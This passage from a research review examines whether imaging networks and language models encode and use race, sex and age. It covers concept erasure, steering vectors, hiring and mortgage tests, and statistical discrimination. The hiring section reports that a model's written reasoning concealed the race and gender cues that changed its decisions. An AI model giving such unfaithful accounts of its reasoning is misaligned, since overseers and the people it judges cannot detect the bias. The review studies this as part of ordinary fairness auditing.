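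Erasure can also reduce accuracy for a third reason, which complicates Sharma's conclusion that every loss is best explained as a shortcut. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that when a group and a disease are associated, erasing the group must either destroy the linear disease signal or leave group information among people with the same diagnosis. In the glaucoma example, suppose a score averages m₁ among people with glaucoma and m₀ among people without it, whatever their age. Its average is then 0.6m₁ + 0.4m₀ among the 70-year-olds and 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀ among the 50-year-olds, a difference of 0.4(m₁ − m₀). Erasing age makes the two averages equal, so either m₁ = m₀ and the score no longer separates the sick from the healthy on average, or the score must now differ by age among people with the same diagnosis.

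The erasure itself may cause part of the loss among unmatched patients, and that part would also disappear after matching. He and colleagues propose erasing only the differences between groups within each diagnosis, which avoids the conflict.

Sharma also found evidence of a shortcut without using erasure. In PAPILA, the patients with glaucoma are older than the healthy people, and among healthy eyes the glaucoma score rose with age (correlations of 0.26 to 0.30). The ten healthy eyes with the highest RETFound scores belonged to people 15 years older than those with the ten lowest-scoring eyes, yet both sets had similar cup-to-disc ratios, a measurement doctors use to look for glaucoma. This comparison covers only twenty eyes, but together with the matched test it makes a shortcut the most likely explanation for the PAPILA results.

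Hospitals usually fine-tune such networks on their own task before using them, and this can strengthen a shortcut without changing accuracy. When Sharma fine-tuned RETFound on PAPILA, its AUROC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On ODIR-5K, a larger collection in which age and glaucoma are only weakly linked, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.91 and the correlation rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15. The two collections differ in both size and confounding, so it isn't clear which explains the different results.

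### Equal ranking, unequal error rates

Sharma tested age and sex, not race. Much of the evidence on race comes from comparing models' errors. Lotfinia and colleagues made the largest such comparison, testing 133 models built on 13 public image encoders (networks that turn images into activations), using about 700,000 images. The 117 chest X-ray models among them often had significantly different false positive rates for different racial groups in the same hospital, but never significantly different AUROCs.

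A uniform shift in one group's scores, as in the earlier example, would produce this pattern. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients and 2 for sick ones, and the model flags anyone above 1. It flags 16% of the healthy and 84% of the sick. In a second group, every score is 0.5 higher, so the model flags 31% of the healthy and 93% of the sick. This group has more false alarms and fewer missed diagnoses, but the AUROC is 0.92 in both groups.

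Lotfinia and colleagues found this trade-off in the real models. Among patients under 40 at one hospital, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays that lacked the finding, compared with 28% for White patients. But they also caught only 50% of findings in the Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in the White patients. This fits the earlier reports of underdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues counted false positives for the label "no finding", which are missed diagnoses. A group whose disease scores are shifted down therefore has a high false positive rate in their study and a low one in Lotfinia and colleagues' study.

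A model that used race could easily produce such a shift. The previous section showed that a model without access to the group adds the group difference γ multiplied by the probability that the person belongs to the group. If a network can read race almost perfectly, that probability is close to 1 for everyone in the group and close to 0 for everyone else, so the model adds nearly γ to every score in the group. But scores can also shift because the patients differ. If patients in one group are older or have other illnesses more often, their X-rays may look more abnormal even when they don't have the finding in question.

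Lotfinia and colleagues tried to remove some of these differences by comparing patients of similar age whose X-rays were taken from the same direction in the same hospital. The race difference in false positive rates remained significant in 88 of the 117 models. It also appeared in all 13 models built on an encoder with random weights, so it does not depend on anything the encoder learned. Pretraining encoders on racially balanced data did not remove it either. These results do not show whether the classifiers on top of the encoders used race, since Glocker and colleagues found that even random activations contain some racial information.

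Racial differences in AUROC may well exist but be too small for the tests to detect. At one hospital, a typical difference had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, even before correcting for the number of models. Between age groups, AUROC differed significantly within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because it doesn't change how a model ranks patients.

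Glocker and colleagues had earlier tested how much the mix of patients explains the differences between racial groups. They resampled the test patients so that the groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rate of disease, without changing the model. The table shows false positive rates at a threshold that gave a rate of 20% across all the original patients.

| Label and collection | Black patients, original | Black patients, resampled | White patients, resampled |
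|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| Fluid around the lungs, CheXpert | 16% | 18% | 21% |
| Fluid around the lungs, MIMIC-CXR | 15% | 16% | 22% |

Most of the apparent underdiagnosis of Black patients under the "no finding" label was therefore due to differences in age and disease, but the gap for fluid around the lungs was not. In CheXpert, the model also ranked Black patients slightly less accurately after resampling, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.87 for White patients. Models trained on one collection and tested on the other had similar gaps, which suggests that the gaps come from the test patients, although the training data from the two American hospitals could also share biases.

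If the problem is a shift, a hospital may be able to fix it without retraining the model. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's threshold first, though they did not test this remedy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already objected to separate thresholds. A threshold for a small group, such as older Hispanic women, is hard to estimate accurately, each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds, and people's self-reported race can change with circumstances. A threshold that works in one hospital may also fail in another.

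### How much do models rely on race?

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the use of race most directly, in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. Using 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, they erased 24 patient characteristics, one at a time, from the activations of six networks. A probe could tell Black from White patients with an average AUROC of 0.83, but erasing race lowered the AUROC for detecting disease by only 0.0015. Sex was even more readable (0.94), but erasing it lowered disease detection by less than 0.001. Heart failure was less readable than either (0.77), but erasing it lowered disease detection by 0.018, the largest drop for any characteristic. How strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding among the patients explained about half of the variation in these drops, while readability explained very little.

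This is good evidence that race contributes little to the ranking of patients, at least when the classifier is linear. A small neural network could still predict race from the activations after erasure with an AUROC of 0.91, so a more flexible classifier might use it.

AUROC is also a poor measure for detecting a shift. In the bell-curve example, suppose the group with the higher scores makes up a fifth of all patients and has the same rate of disease as everyone else. The AUROC for all patients is then 0.917, compared with 0.921 if nobody's scores were shifted. A shift that nearly doubles one group's false positive rate therefore lowers the overall AUROC by only about 0.004, so a drop of 0.0015 does not rule out that the model uses race in a way that matters at the threshold. Kim and colleagues found that erasing race barely changed the AUROC gap between racial groups (0.071 before and 0.070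 after), but a uniform shift would not have caused that gap.

Networks trained on brain MRI can learn a demographic shortcut if diagnosis and demographic group are strongly correlated in the training data. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on deliberately skewed data, in which one sex made up most of the patients and the other most of the healthy people. Performance fell significantly when they tested the networks on data with the opposite skew. The brain regions that the skewed networks came to rely on also overlapped with those that other networks used to recognise sex (rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.85). For race, the drop was smaller and the correlations were only 0.32 and 0.08, but the dataset had just 85 Black participants, too few to skew the training data as heavily. Ordinary training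 data are usually less skewed than the data in this experiment, so the results may not apply to networks trained on them.

Removing race from the images before training is difficult, partly because networks can read it from anatomy as well as from the effects of the scanner. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, separated scans into anatomy and contrast, which depends on the scanner and its settings. Averaged over Black and White participants, networks identified race correctly 93% of the time from anatomy and 68% from contrast, and accuracy from contrast often fell to chance on data from another source. Standardising scanners would therefore leave most of the racial information in the images, while removing anatomy could remove signs of disease.

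In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cropped each chest X-ray to a box around the lungs. On CheXpert, which they had not used for training, cropping lowered a race probe's AUROC from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely changed diagnostic AUROC, which went from 0.742 to 0.738. They conclude that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning, but the probe measured only how well race could be read, not whether the diagnostic model used it. The average race gap in diagnostic AUROC narrowed from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but widened slightly from 0.033 to 0.035 on MIMIC-CXR.

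Researchers disagree about what it implies that a model can read race from an image. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) argues that encoding demographic attributes leads to fairness gaps. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their disease models used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects. Sutariya and Petersen read that work as showing that racial shortcuts are minor, if they exist at all. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) offers a direct way to test whether encoding leads to fairness gaps. It trains models to encode an attribute more or less strongly and checks whether the fairness gap changes. Sharma's matched test could also be run on race, by pairing sick and healthy patients of the same race, age and sex. The test would need to record each group's false positive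 rate, as well as the AUROC, before and after erasure to catch a shift.

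## Where do language models hold group membership, and does it drive their decisions?

Testing whether a model uses group membership is much easier with a language model than with one that reads X-rays, because a researcher can quickly change the name on a résumé but cannot change a patient's race on an X-ray. Finding where a language model holds that information requires access to its activations, so most of this work uses open models, which anyone can download and inspect.

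### Finding and editing a group direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. Each token's activations can draw on all the tokens before it, so by the end of a loan application they may carry the applicant's name, income and credit score. To find a group direction, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that ideally differ only in the group signal, and average the activations at a given layer over each set. As with the medical images, the direction d is the difference between the two averages, μ₁ − μ₀, and u is the same direction with length 1. Besides erasing this direction, researchers can edit the activations x in two other ways while the model runs:

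- Steering adds a multiple of the direction, x′ = x + αd. A positive α pushes x towards group 1 and a negative α pushes it towards group 0.
- Affine editing moves the part of x that lies along the direction to the midpoint between the groups, x′ = x − (u·x − b)u, where b = ½(u·μ₁ + u·μ₀).

In the earlier two-number example, the group averages were (4, 3) and (1, −1), and u was (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 4.8 and −0.2 along the direction, so b = 2.3. Erasure moved both averages to (1.12, −0.84), but affine editing moves them to (2.5, 1), halfway between where they started. Both methods close the gap between the averages, but affine editing keeps the activations closer to the values that later layers normally receive. This can matter a great deal, since Google's Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers when Karvonen and Marks tried plain erasure on them.

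### Hiring decisions that change with a name

Karvonen and Marks asked language models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs, using 111 real résumés and changing only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple setting the instructions worked, and interview rates differed between groups by at most about 2 percentage points.

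The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared even with the same instructions. The racial gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B went from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models in mid-2025, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description and they answered only yes or no. Asking these models to reason in writing first removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also required a top candidate.

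Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The cause remains unclear. The language about diversity on Meta's careers page doesn't seem to explain the gaps, which were about as large after the researchers deleted it.

Removing names from résumés would not solve the problem. In another test, the only group signal was a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so this result alone does not prove that the models inferred race.

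The models' written reasoning also failed to reveal the gaps. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race and gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. One résumé described a long IT career in government and the military. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the skills would transfer to a technology company and recommended an interview. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, it counted the same background against him and recommended rejection. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have found nothing wrong with it.

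Karvonen and Marks then applied affine editing to four open models, at every layer and every token. They took the race and gender directions from a separate set of computer-written scenarios rather than from the résumés. The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also shrank the gap between colleges, which is the best evidence that race accounted for much of that gap. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models and by 3.7 for the smallest, Gemma-3 12B.

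A less obvious drawback of the edit is that it changed overall acceptance rates. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Correcting bias cannot fully explain these shifts, though Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to that. If two equally large groups have rates 12 points apart and both move to the same rate somewhere in between, the average changes by at most 6 points. The edit must also have made Gemma more lenient and Mistral stricter in general, so an employer who used it would have to check the model's standards again.

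*DSO* (2025) found that existing steering methods made models' choices less stereotypical overall but often increased bias within individual occupations. A model that prefers men as both doctors and nurses follows the stereotype for doctors and defies it for nurses, so the two can cancel out in an overall measure. The résumé tests covered only IT jobs, so they could not have detected this.

### Equal outputs, unequal activations

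In the hiring tests, changing the applicant's name changed the decision, so the models were using group membership. In other tasks, the models' activations differ between groups, but their outputs barely differ.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such differences in the level of expertise a model assigns to a person. They averaged activations over sentences typical of an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and over sentences typical of a beginner, and used the difference between the two averages as an expertise direction. A person's expertise score is how far the activations at the last token lie along that direction.

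To check that the direction affects behaviour, they steered along it. Steering towards expertise made models answer work-related questions in more complex language, and steering away from it made the answers simpler. It also changed how often models recommended hiring people in a version of the résumé task:

| Model | Steered towards beginner | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
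| Gemma-2 2B | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 53% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama-3 8B | 41% | 95% | 99% |

Fuentes and Mueller then asked 2,000 questions from 20 occupations and changed only how the user described themselves. Gemma-2 2B gave White and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, but users who said they had a high income generally got more complex answers. For Gemma-2 9B, the expertise scores would suggest the opposite.

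The paper's main text reports these hidden differences in the hiring task too, but its detailed results show no significant difference between groups in either expertise scores or hiring rates. Gemma-2 9B's average score, for example, was between 67.0 and 67.3 for Black and White men and women alike. Steering Llama-3 8B along the expertise direction raised its hiring rate, but the candidates it rejected often had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so the model may not normally base its hiring decisions on that direction.

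The mortgage experiment in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) raises the same problem with larger effects. Gemma-3 12B approved or denied 1,500 pairs of made-up applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county and differed only in the name, which was more common among Black Americans in one and among White Americans in the other. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, of which 12 favoured the White name and 10 the Black name.

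The average difference between the model's activations for the two sets of applications grew from almost zero in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying a racial signal and then suppressing it. But activations as a whole also get larger in later layers, and the difference was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked.

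To test whether this difference could change decisions, the researchers multiplied it by factors of 5 to 40 and added it to the activations of 32 approved applicants with White names. Adding it at 40 times its normal size in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Shifting the activations of denied applicants with Black names towards the White average changed far fewer decisions. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, decisions about applicants with Black names were instead the easiest to change. Steering made Llama-3.1-8B incoherent, so it gave no reliable result.

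As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann steered with the average difference between two sets of names from the same racial group. This changed far fewer decisions, but the difference was also much smaller, so multiplying it by the same number made the steering weaker. A fairer control would have scaled it to the same length first.

The main reason to be cautious is the size of the push. Swapping a White name for a Black one applies the normal difference at every layer, and this changed 22 of 1,500 decisions. A push 40 times as large is about 40% of the size of the activations themselves, and a real application is unlikely to produce one. The experiment does show that pushing the activations along this direction can change the model's decisions. Deliberate tampering can exploit similar weaknesses, and the researchers also produced biased approvals by rewriting the model's instructions and by retraining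 a tiny part of it.

### Looking for race in a dictionary of features

A group direction combines everything that differs between two sets of prompts. Researchers can try to separate these differences with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature represents one concept, which researchers identify by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

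Tripathy and Buckmann tried this at four layers of Gemma-3, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features. They ranked the features by how much each differed between Black and White names after accounting for the financial details, but the top features had no recognisable connection to race. The information may be spread over many features, or the dictionaries may have been too small to include a feature for it.

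Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, did find a single feature that distinguished Black from White patients based on their hospital notes. Its AUROC was 0.63 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.72 in Gemma-2 9B, even though only 4.3% of the notes mentioned the patient's race. The feature responded to the words "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Long clinical notes offer many more clues to race than a name on a mortgage application, which may be why this search succeeded.

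When the researchers increased this feature and asked whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. As in the hiring study, race never appeared as a factor in the models' reasoning. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so increasing it might raise predictions of belligerence even if race played no part. These numbers therefore probably overstate the effect of race itself.

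Removing the feature helped in a simple task. When asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, Gemma-2 2B made the patient Black 88% of the time. Telling it to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and removing the feature lowered it to 46%. But removal had little effect in more realistic tasks, such as judging from a hospital note whether a patient is at risk of a condition. In those tasks, removing all the race-related features identified (seven in one model and nine in the other) changed the model's preference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the racial gap in four of five tasks and overcorrecting in the fifth.

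Karvonen and Marks had found the reverse, that instructions failed and the internal edit worked. This may be partly because they edited the whole average difference between groups, whereas a handful of features captures only some of it. They also edited every layer, but that probably matters less, since Ahsan and Wallace got no better results from removing features at five layers. An auditor who finds no race feature in a dictionary has little reason to conclude that the model ignores race.

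### Is a hidden difference a warning?

Tripathy and Buckmann want regulators to have models' internals tested as well as their outputs, because a model that passes an output test may still behave differently when its inputs change. One could reply that an association harms nobody unless it affects a decision. A model that had no information about demographic groups would also be worse at legitimate tasks, such as explaining which patients are at higher risk of a disease.

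A model can represent two groups differently without that difference changing its decisions. In the two-number example, the groups differ by (3, 4). If the rest of the model weights the two activations by 4 and −3, the difference adds 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0 to the score. With weights of 4 and −2, it adds 4. The activations are the same in both cases, so neither measuring the difference nor running a probe can show which model discriminates. Later layers are not simple weighted sums, so their response may also depend on the rest of the prompt, and a difference that has no effect in one application could matter in another.

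The best evidence that hidden differences can predict behaviour comes from *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), in which Cyberey, Ji and Evans asked four models to rate 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. In one test they stated each applicant's gender. In another they left it out and steered the models along a gender direction. They scaled the steering to the range of gender signals each model showed in other text, which is far more realistic than steering by 40 times the normal difference. Then they tried names that are given almost only to girls or almost only to boys. The table shows women's chance of a "bad" rating minus men's, in percentage points.

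| Model | Gender stated | Steering | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 |

An auditor who only stated applicants' gender would have passed Llama-3.1 and concluded that Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, slightly disadvantaged women. Steering correctly predicted that using names instead would show a larger gap in both models, in women's favour. The scale chosen for steering partly determines how closely the sizes of the steering and name gaps match, but it doesn't affect the direction of the gap. In college admissions and medical questions, most models had gaps of less than 1 point by either method.

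One result in the same study favours the sceptics. The models decided whether to convict a defendant based only on a sample of the defendant's speech. Steering towards the Black end of a race direction raised conviction rates in all four models tested, by 2 to 20 points. But when the prompt stated the speaker's race, the models convicted Black speakers less often than White speakers, by 6 to 15 points. Cyberey and colleagues take this as a sign that tests based on inputs are unreliable. However, the internal test also got the direction of the effect wrong for an input that a real user could easily submit.

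Studies of stereotypes also give the internal measures some support. Earlier work had found only weak links between the associations inside models and those in their outputs, but it often measured the two with different prompts. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) used the same neutral prompts for both, such as "My friend is a nurse". The more a job's activations leaned towards women, the more often the models described the person as a woman. Training the models to avoid gender bias made their outputs more balanced but left the internal associations in place. Asking the models to describe people as was usual in the 1950s brought the stereotypes back to their outputs. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) also found a moderate correlation of 0.55 between internal and expressed gender stereotypes in the chat version of Llama-2, and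 a weaker one in the older model BERT.

Search engines and screening tools often rank images or people directly by a model's activations, without using its outputs. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that models that process both images and text often associated florists and nurses with women internally but called them male when forced to choose. A company that reuses those activations bypasses whatever corrects or distorts the model's answers, so a hidden difference between groups can affect people even if the original model passes every output test.

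Removing as much group information as possible could make a model more biased. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, made models less likely to treat the words "black" and "white" as referring to race in ambiguous prompts. Their implicit bias increased, apparently because they no longer detected when race was relevant.

Testing whether hidden differences predict future failures could settle the disagreement. Researchers would take many models that pass a standard output test, steer each model's activations no further than real inputs move them, and rank the models by how much their decisions change. They would then test every model on new, realistic applications with different names, colleges, neighbourhoods and employers. If the models ranked most sensitive showed the largest gaps between groups, internal tests would be worth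 requiring even for systems with fair outputs. If the ranking predicted those gaps no better than the original output test did, the sceptics would be right about ordinary use, though tampering and reused activations would remain separate concerns. Karvonen and Marks tried something similar and saw hints that models with more race and gender features active during simple tests had larger gaps in realistic ones. But they had only a few models and many ways to analyse them, and their attempts to predict which anti-discrimination instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

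## Do language models give group membership the weight the data justify?

An employer who cannot tell how well an applicant would do a job may fall back on beliefs about the applicant's group. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory of it in the early 1970s. The employer need not dislike the group, and the beliefs may be accurate or inaccurate. The tests in the previous section showed that language models sometimes use group membership in their decisions, but not whether they use it more than the evidence supports.

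### Belief, accuracy and weight

Suppose an employer gives applicants a test that measures their ability with some error. If ability and error both follow bell curves, the best estimate of one applicant's ability is

estimate = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average

Here w is the variance of ability within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It is close to 1 for a precise test and 0 when there is no test. Suppose the average is 60 in group 1 and 50 in group 2, and one applicant from each group scores 70. With a precise test (w = 0.8), the estimates are 68 and 66. With a less precise test (w = 0.4), they are 64 and 58, and with no test they are 60 and 50. If the goal is only accuracy, an employer should give group membership more weight when they know less about the applicant.

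This separates three questions about a model: what it encodes about each group's outcomes, whether that information is accurate, and how much weight the information gets in a decision. Decisions alone are not enough to answer them. With the good test, the correct gap between the two applicants is 2 points. An employer who wrongly believes the averages differ by 20 points would produce a gap of 4, but so would one who knows the true difference of 10 points and gives it twice the right weight. An employer who underestimates the difference at 5 points and gives it twice the right weight would produce the correct gap of 2.

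### What models believe about groups

The early evidence on beliefs comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed that embeddings reproduce many associations that psychologists had measured in people. They also measured how strongly 50 occupation names were associated with women, and compared this with the share of women in each job. Caliskan put the correlation at 90% in Popular Science's *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found a weaker correlation, about 0.68, and also found that embeddings tracked changes in women's employment over the decades. *Biased Embeddings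 from Wild Data* (2018) found a correlation of 0.57 for 62 British occupations.

A high correlation does not rule out exaggeration. Predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% women would correlate perfectly with true shares of 30%, 50% and 70%.

Today's language models still rank occupations much as the labour statistics do, but post-training shifts the whole ranking towards women. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 write stories about workers whose gender the prompt left out. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of post-training as before it, 2.77 times as high after the second and 3.14 times as high after the third. If the original model had made 40% of the workers women, the version after the third stage would make 68% of them women.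 The stories overstated women's share of all but the most male-dominated jobs, but carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly men. The training text for the first stage does not explain the shift, because it contained only 7.7% more female than male words and its mentions of these occupations mostly referred to men.

Models that work with images make the opposite error and underrepresent women. Women are 48% of scientists in US statistics but only 1–18% of the scientists in generated pictures, according to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026). In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, four models that had to guess the sex of a hairdresser in an ambiguous image chose male 88–97% of the time, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. No single one of these results should therefore be generalized to all models. A story also doesn't have to match the statistics.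 Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that tasks like writing a story leave open whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it should be.

Predicting what real people said is a fairer test of accuracy. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 models to rate texts for qualities such as offensiveness, with and without a demographic profile to imitate. They then compared the results with ratings by people from each group. Adding a profile moved the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups. Only post-trained models showed this asymmetry. Asking a post-trained model to answer as a member of a minority group can therefore represent that group's views less accurately than not mentioning the group.

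### How much group membership counts in hiring

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, measured the weight that 29 models give to group membership when they choose between job candidates. They generated 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations, which together cover nearly half of US employment. Each résumé had eight versions, each stating a different combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications.

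A regression estimated how much each attribute and qualification changed the odds that a model would choose a candidate. For group attributes, the result is the log discrimination ratio, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two groups' hiring rates when qualifications are equal. Zero means equal treatment. Across the 20 post-trained models, the value for women was 0.119, so the models chose women about 13% more often than otherwise identical men (e^0.119 ≈ 1.13). They chose Black candidates 8% more often than White candidates and disabled candidates 6% less often than those without a disability.

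These effects are modest in a single decision. A woman competing with an otherwise identical man would win about 53 times out of 100, and being a woman counted for about as much as an extra year of education. The effects of gender and race were consistent across models, with all 20 favouring women and 18 favouring Black candidates, but the models differed on disability. Human employers in earlier experiments behaved differently, giving 32% fewer positive responses to Black applicants, 41% fewer to disabled applicants and 4% more to women.

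To find out what post-training contributes, Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten models with their versions before post-training. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew by 396% and 413%, and the disability penalty by 152%. But post-training also made the models pay far more attention to qualifications, whose weights grew by 235% to 352%. Before it, the models chose almost at random, so nothing about a candidate mattered much. Dividing each group effect by the value of a year's work experience in the same models gives a different picture:

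| | Log ratio before | Log ratio after | Worth in experience before | Worth in experience after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.026 | +0.126 | +3.3 months | +3.8 months |
| Black candidates | +0.019 | +0.096 | +2.4 months | +2.9 months |
| Disabled candidates | −0.035 | −0.087 | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

Post-training barely changed the advantages for women and Black candidates relative to the effect of experience, and it shrank the relative penalty for disability. The paper's title is right in the sense that a candidate's group has more effect on who gets the job after post-training. Disability lowers an applicant's chances more with a post-trained model than with one that picks nearly at random. But post-training did not generally increase the weight models give to groups relative to qualifications.

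The choices also show that a model can associate a job with one gender without favouring that gender in hiring. Before post-training, models favoured women more in occupations that employ more women. After post-training, this pattern was no longer statistically significant, and models favoured women even in occupations that employ few of them. OLMo 3, for example, rarely writes about female carpenters but favours women when choosing between candidates.

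Statistical discrimination predicts that group membership should matter more when a model knows less about a candidate. Some candidates had no work experience, so their résumés lacked the section that also described their general skills. For them, the disability penalty grew from 0.072 to 0.121, and women's advantage fell from 0.136 to 0.096. The change for Black candidates was small enough to be due to chance. Among the matched models, post-training added a penalty of 0.05 to 0.07 for missing experience in all three groups. It also made models reward general skills more strongly in these groups than in others. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) similarly found little average discrimination on a European freelance marketplace, but different weights on the same skills for different groups.

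Wang, Shen and Thaler see a parallel with human employers, who may expect less of a group when evidence is missing but infer more from the same credentials. The parallel is plausible for disability. For women, a higher estimate of average ability can't fully explain the results, because under the formula above their advantage would then grow when evidence is missing, not shrink. A missing work section also implies that the candidate has never worked, so hiding the details of experienced candidates' jobs would be a cleaner test.

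The researchers also looked for the effect inside the models by changing one candidate's stated group and measuring, at each layer, how far this pushed the activations towards choosing that candidate. Unlike a group direction, this measure counts only differences that favour one answer over the other. In the larger OLMo 3 model, post-training barely changed the measure in the early layers, but by the last layer it had shifted it by +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black candidates and −0.083 for disabled candidates. The last layer almost directly determines the answer, so these shifts are mostly the hiring results measured in another way.

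A possible cause is the safety material in OLMo 3's post-training data, which contains 34% fewer conversations advocating equality for disabled people than for women, and 40% fewer than for racial groups. The researchers did not retrain the model with more of this material, so the only evidence for this explanation is a comparison of three groups.

The study measures how much weight models give to group membership, but it cannot determine the right weight. The candidates are invented and never do the job, so there are no outcomes to check the models' choices against. Wang, Shen and Thaler therefore leave open whether the models' beliefs about groups are accurate.

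### Tests with a known right weight

Researchers can calculate the right weight for group membership if they create the outcome themselves. Wu and Xiao (2026) did this with simulated patients in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*. They showed four models two patients at a time, each described by numbers such as biomarker levels, and had the models choose which to treat first. Some of the numbers were proxies for membership in one of two groups, but the prompt never mentioned the groups. Wu and Xiao replaced one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group, and recorded how much this changed the probability that the model chose that patient. They call this change reliance.

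Two standards define the right amount of reliance on group membership. One is the rule that generated the patients' true risk. The other is a Bayesian regression fitted to the 80 example patients in the language model's prompt, which is fairer because it has no more evidence than the model. Both standards are given the same choices as the model, with the same values swapped.

When the proxies had no connection with risk, the regression's average reliance on them was zero. The models' reliance was 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Prior expectations about what the proxies mean are a poor justification for this reliance, because at the noise level in this experiment, a regression on uncorrelated inputs gives its starting assumptions only about 0.3% of the weight and the examples the rest.

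Wu and Xiao then made the proxies increasingly predictive, until the regression's reliance on them reached 23 points. The models' reliance hardly changed. In three of them, it rose by an average of 0.05 points for each point the regression's rose. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when it should have been 0 and 21 when it should have been 23, so an auditor who tested it only on the most predictive proxies would have concluded that it weighted them about right.

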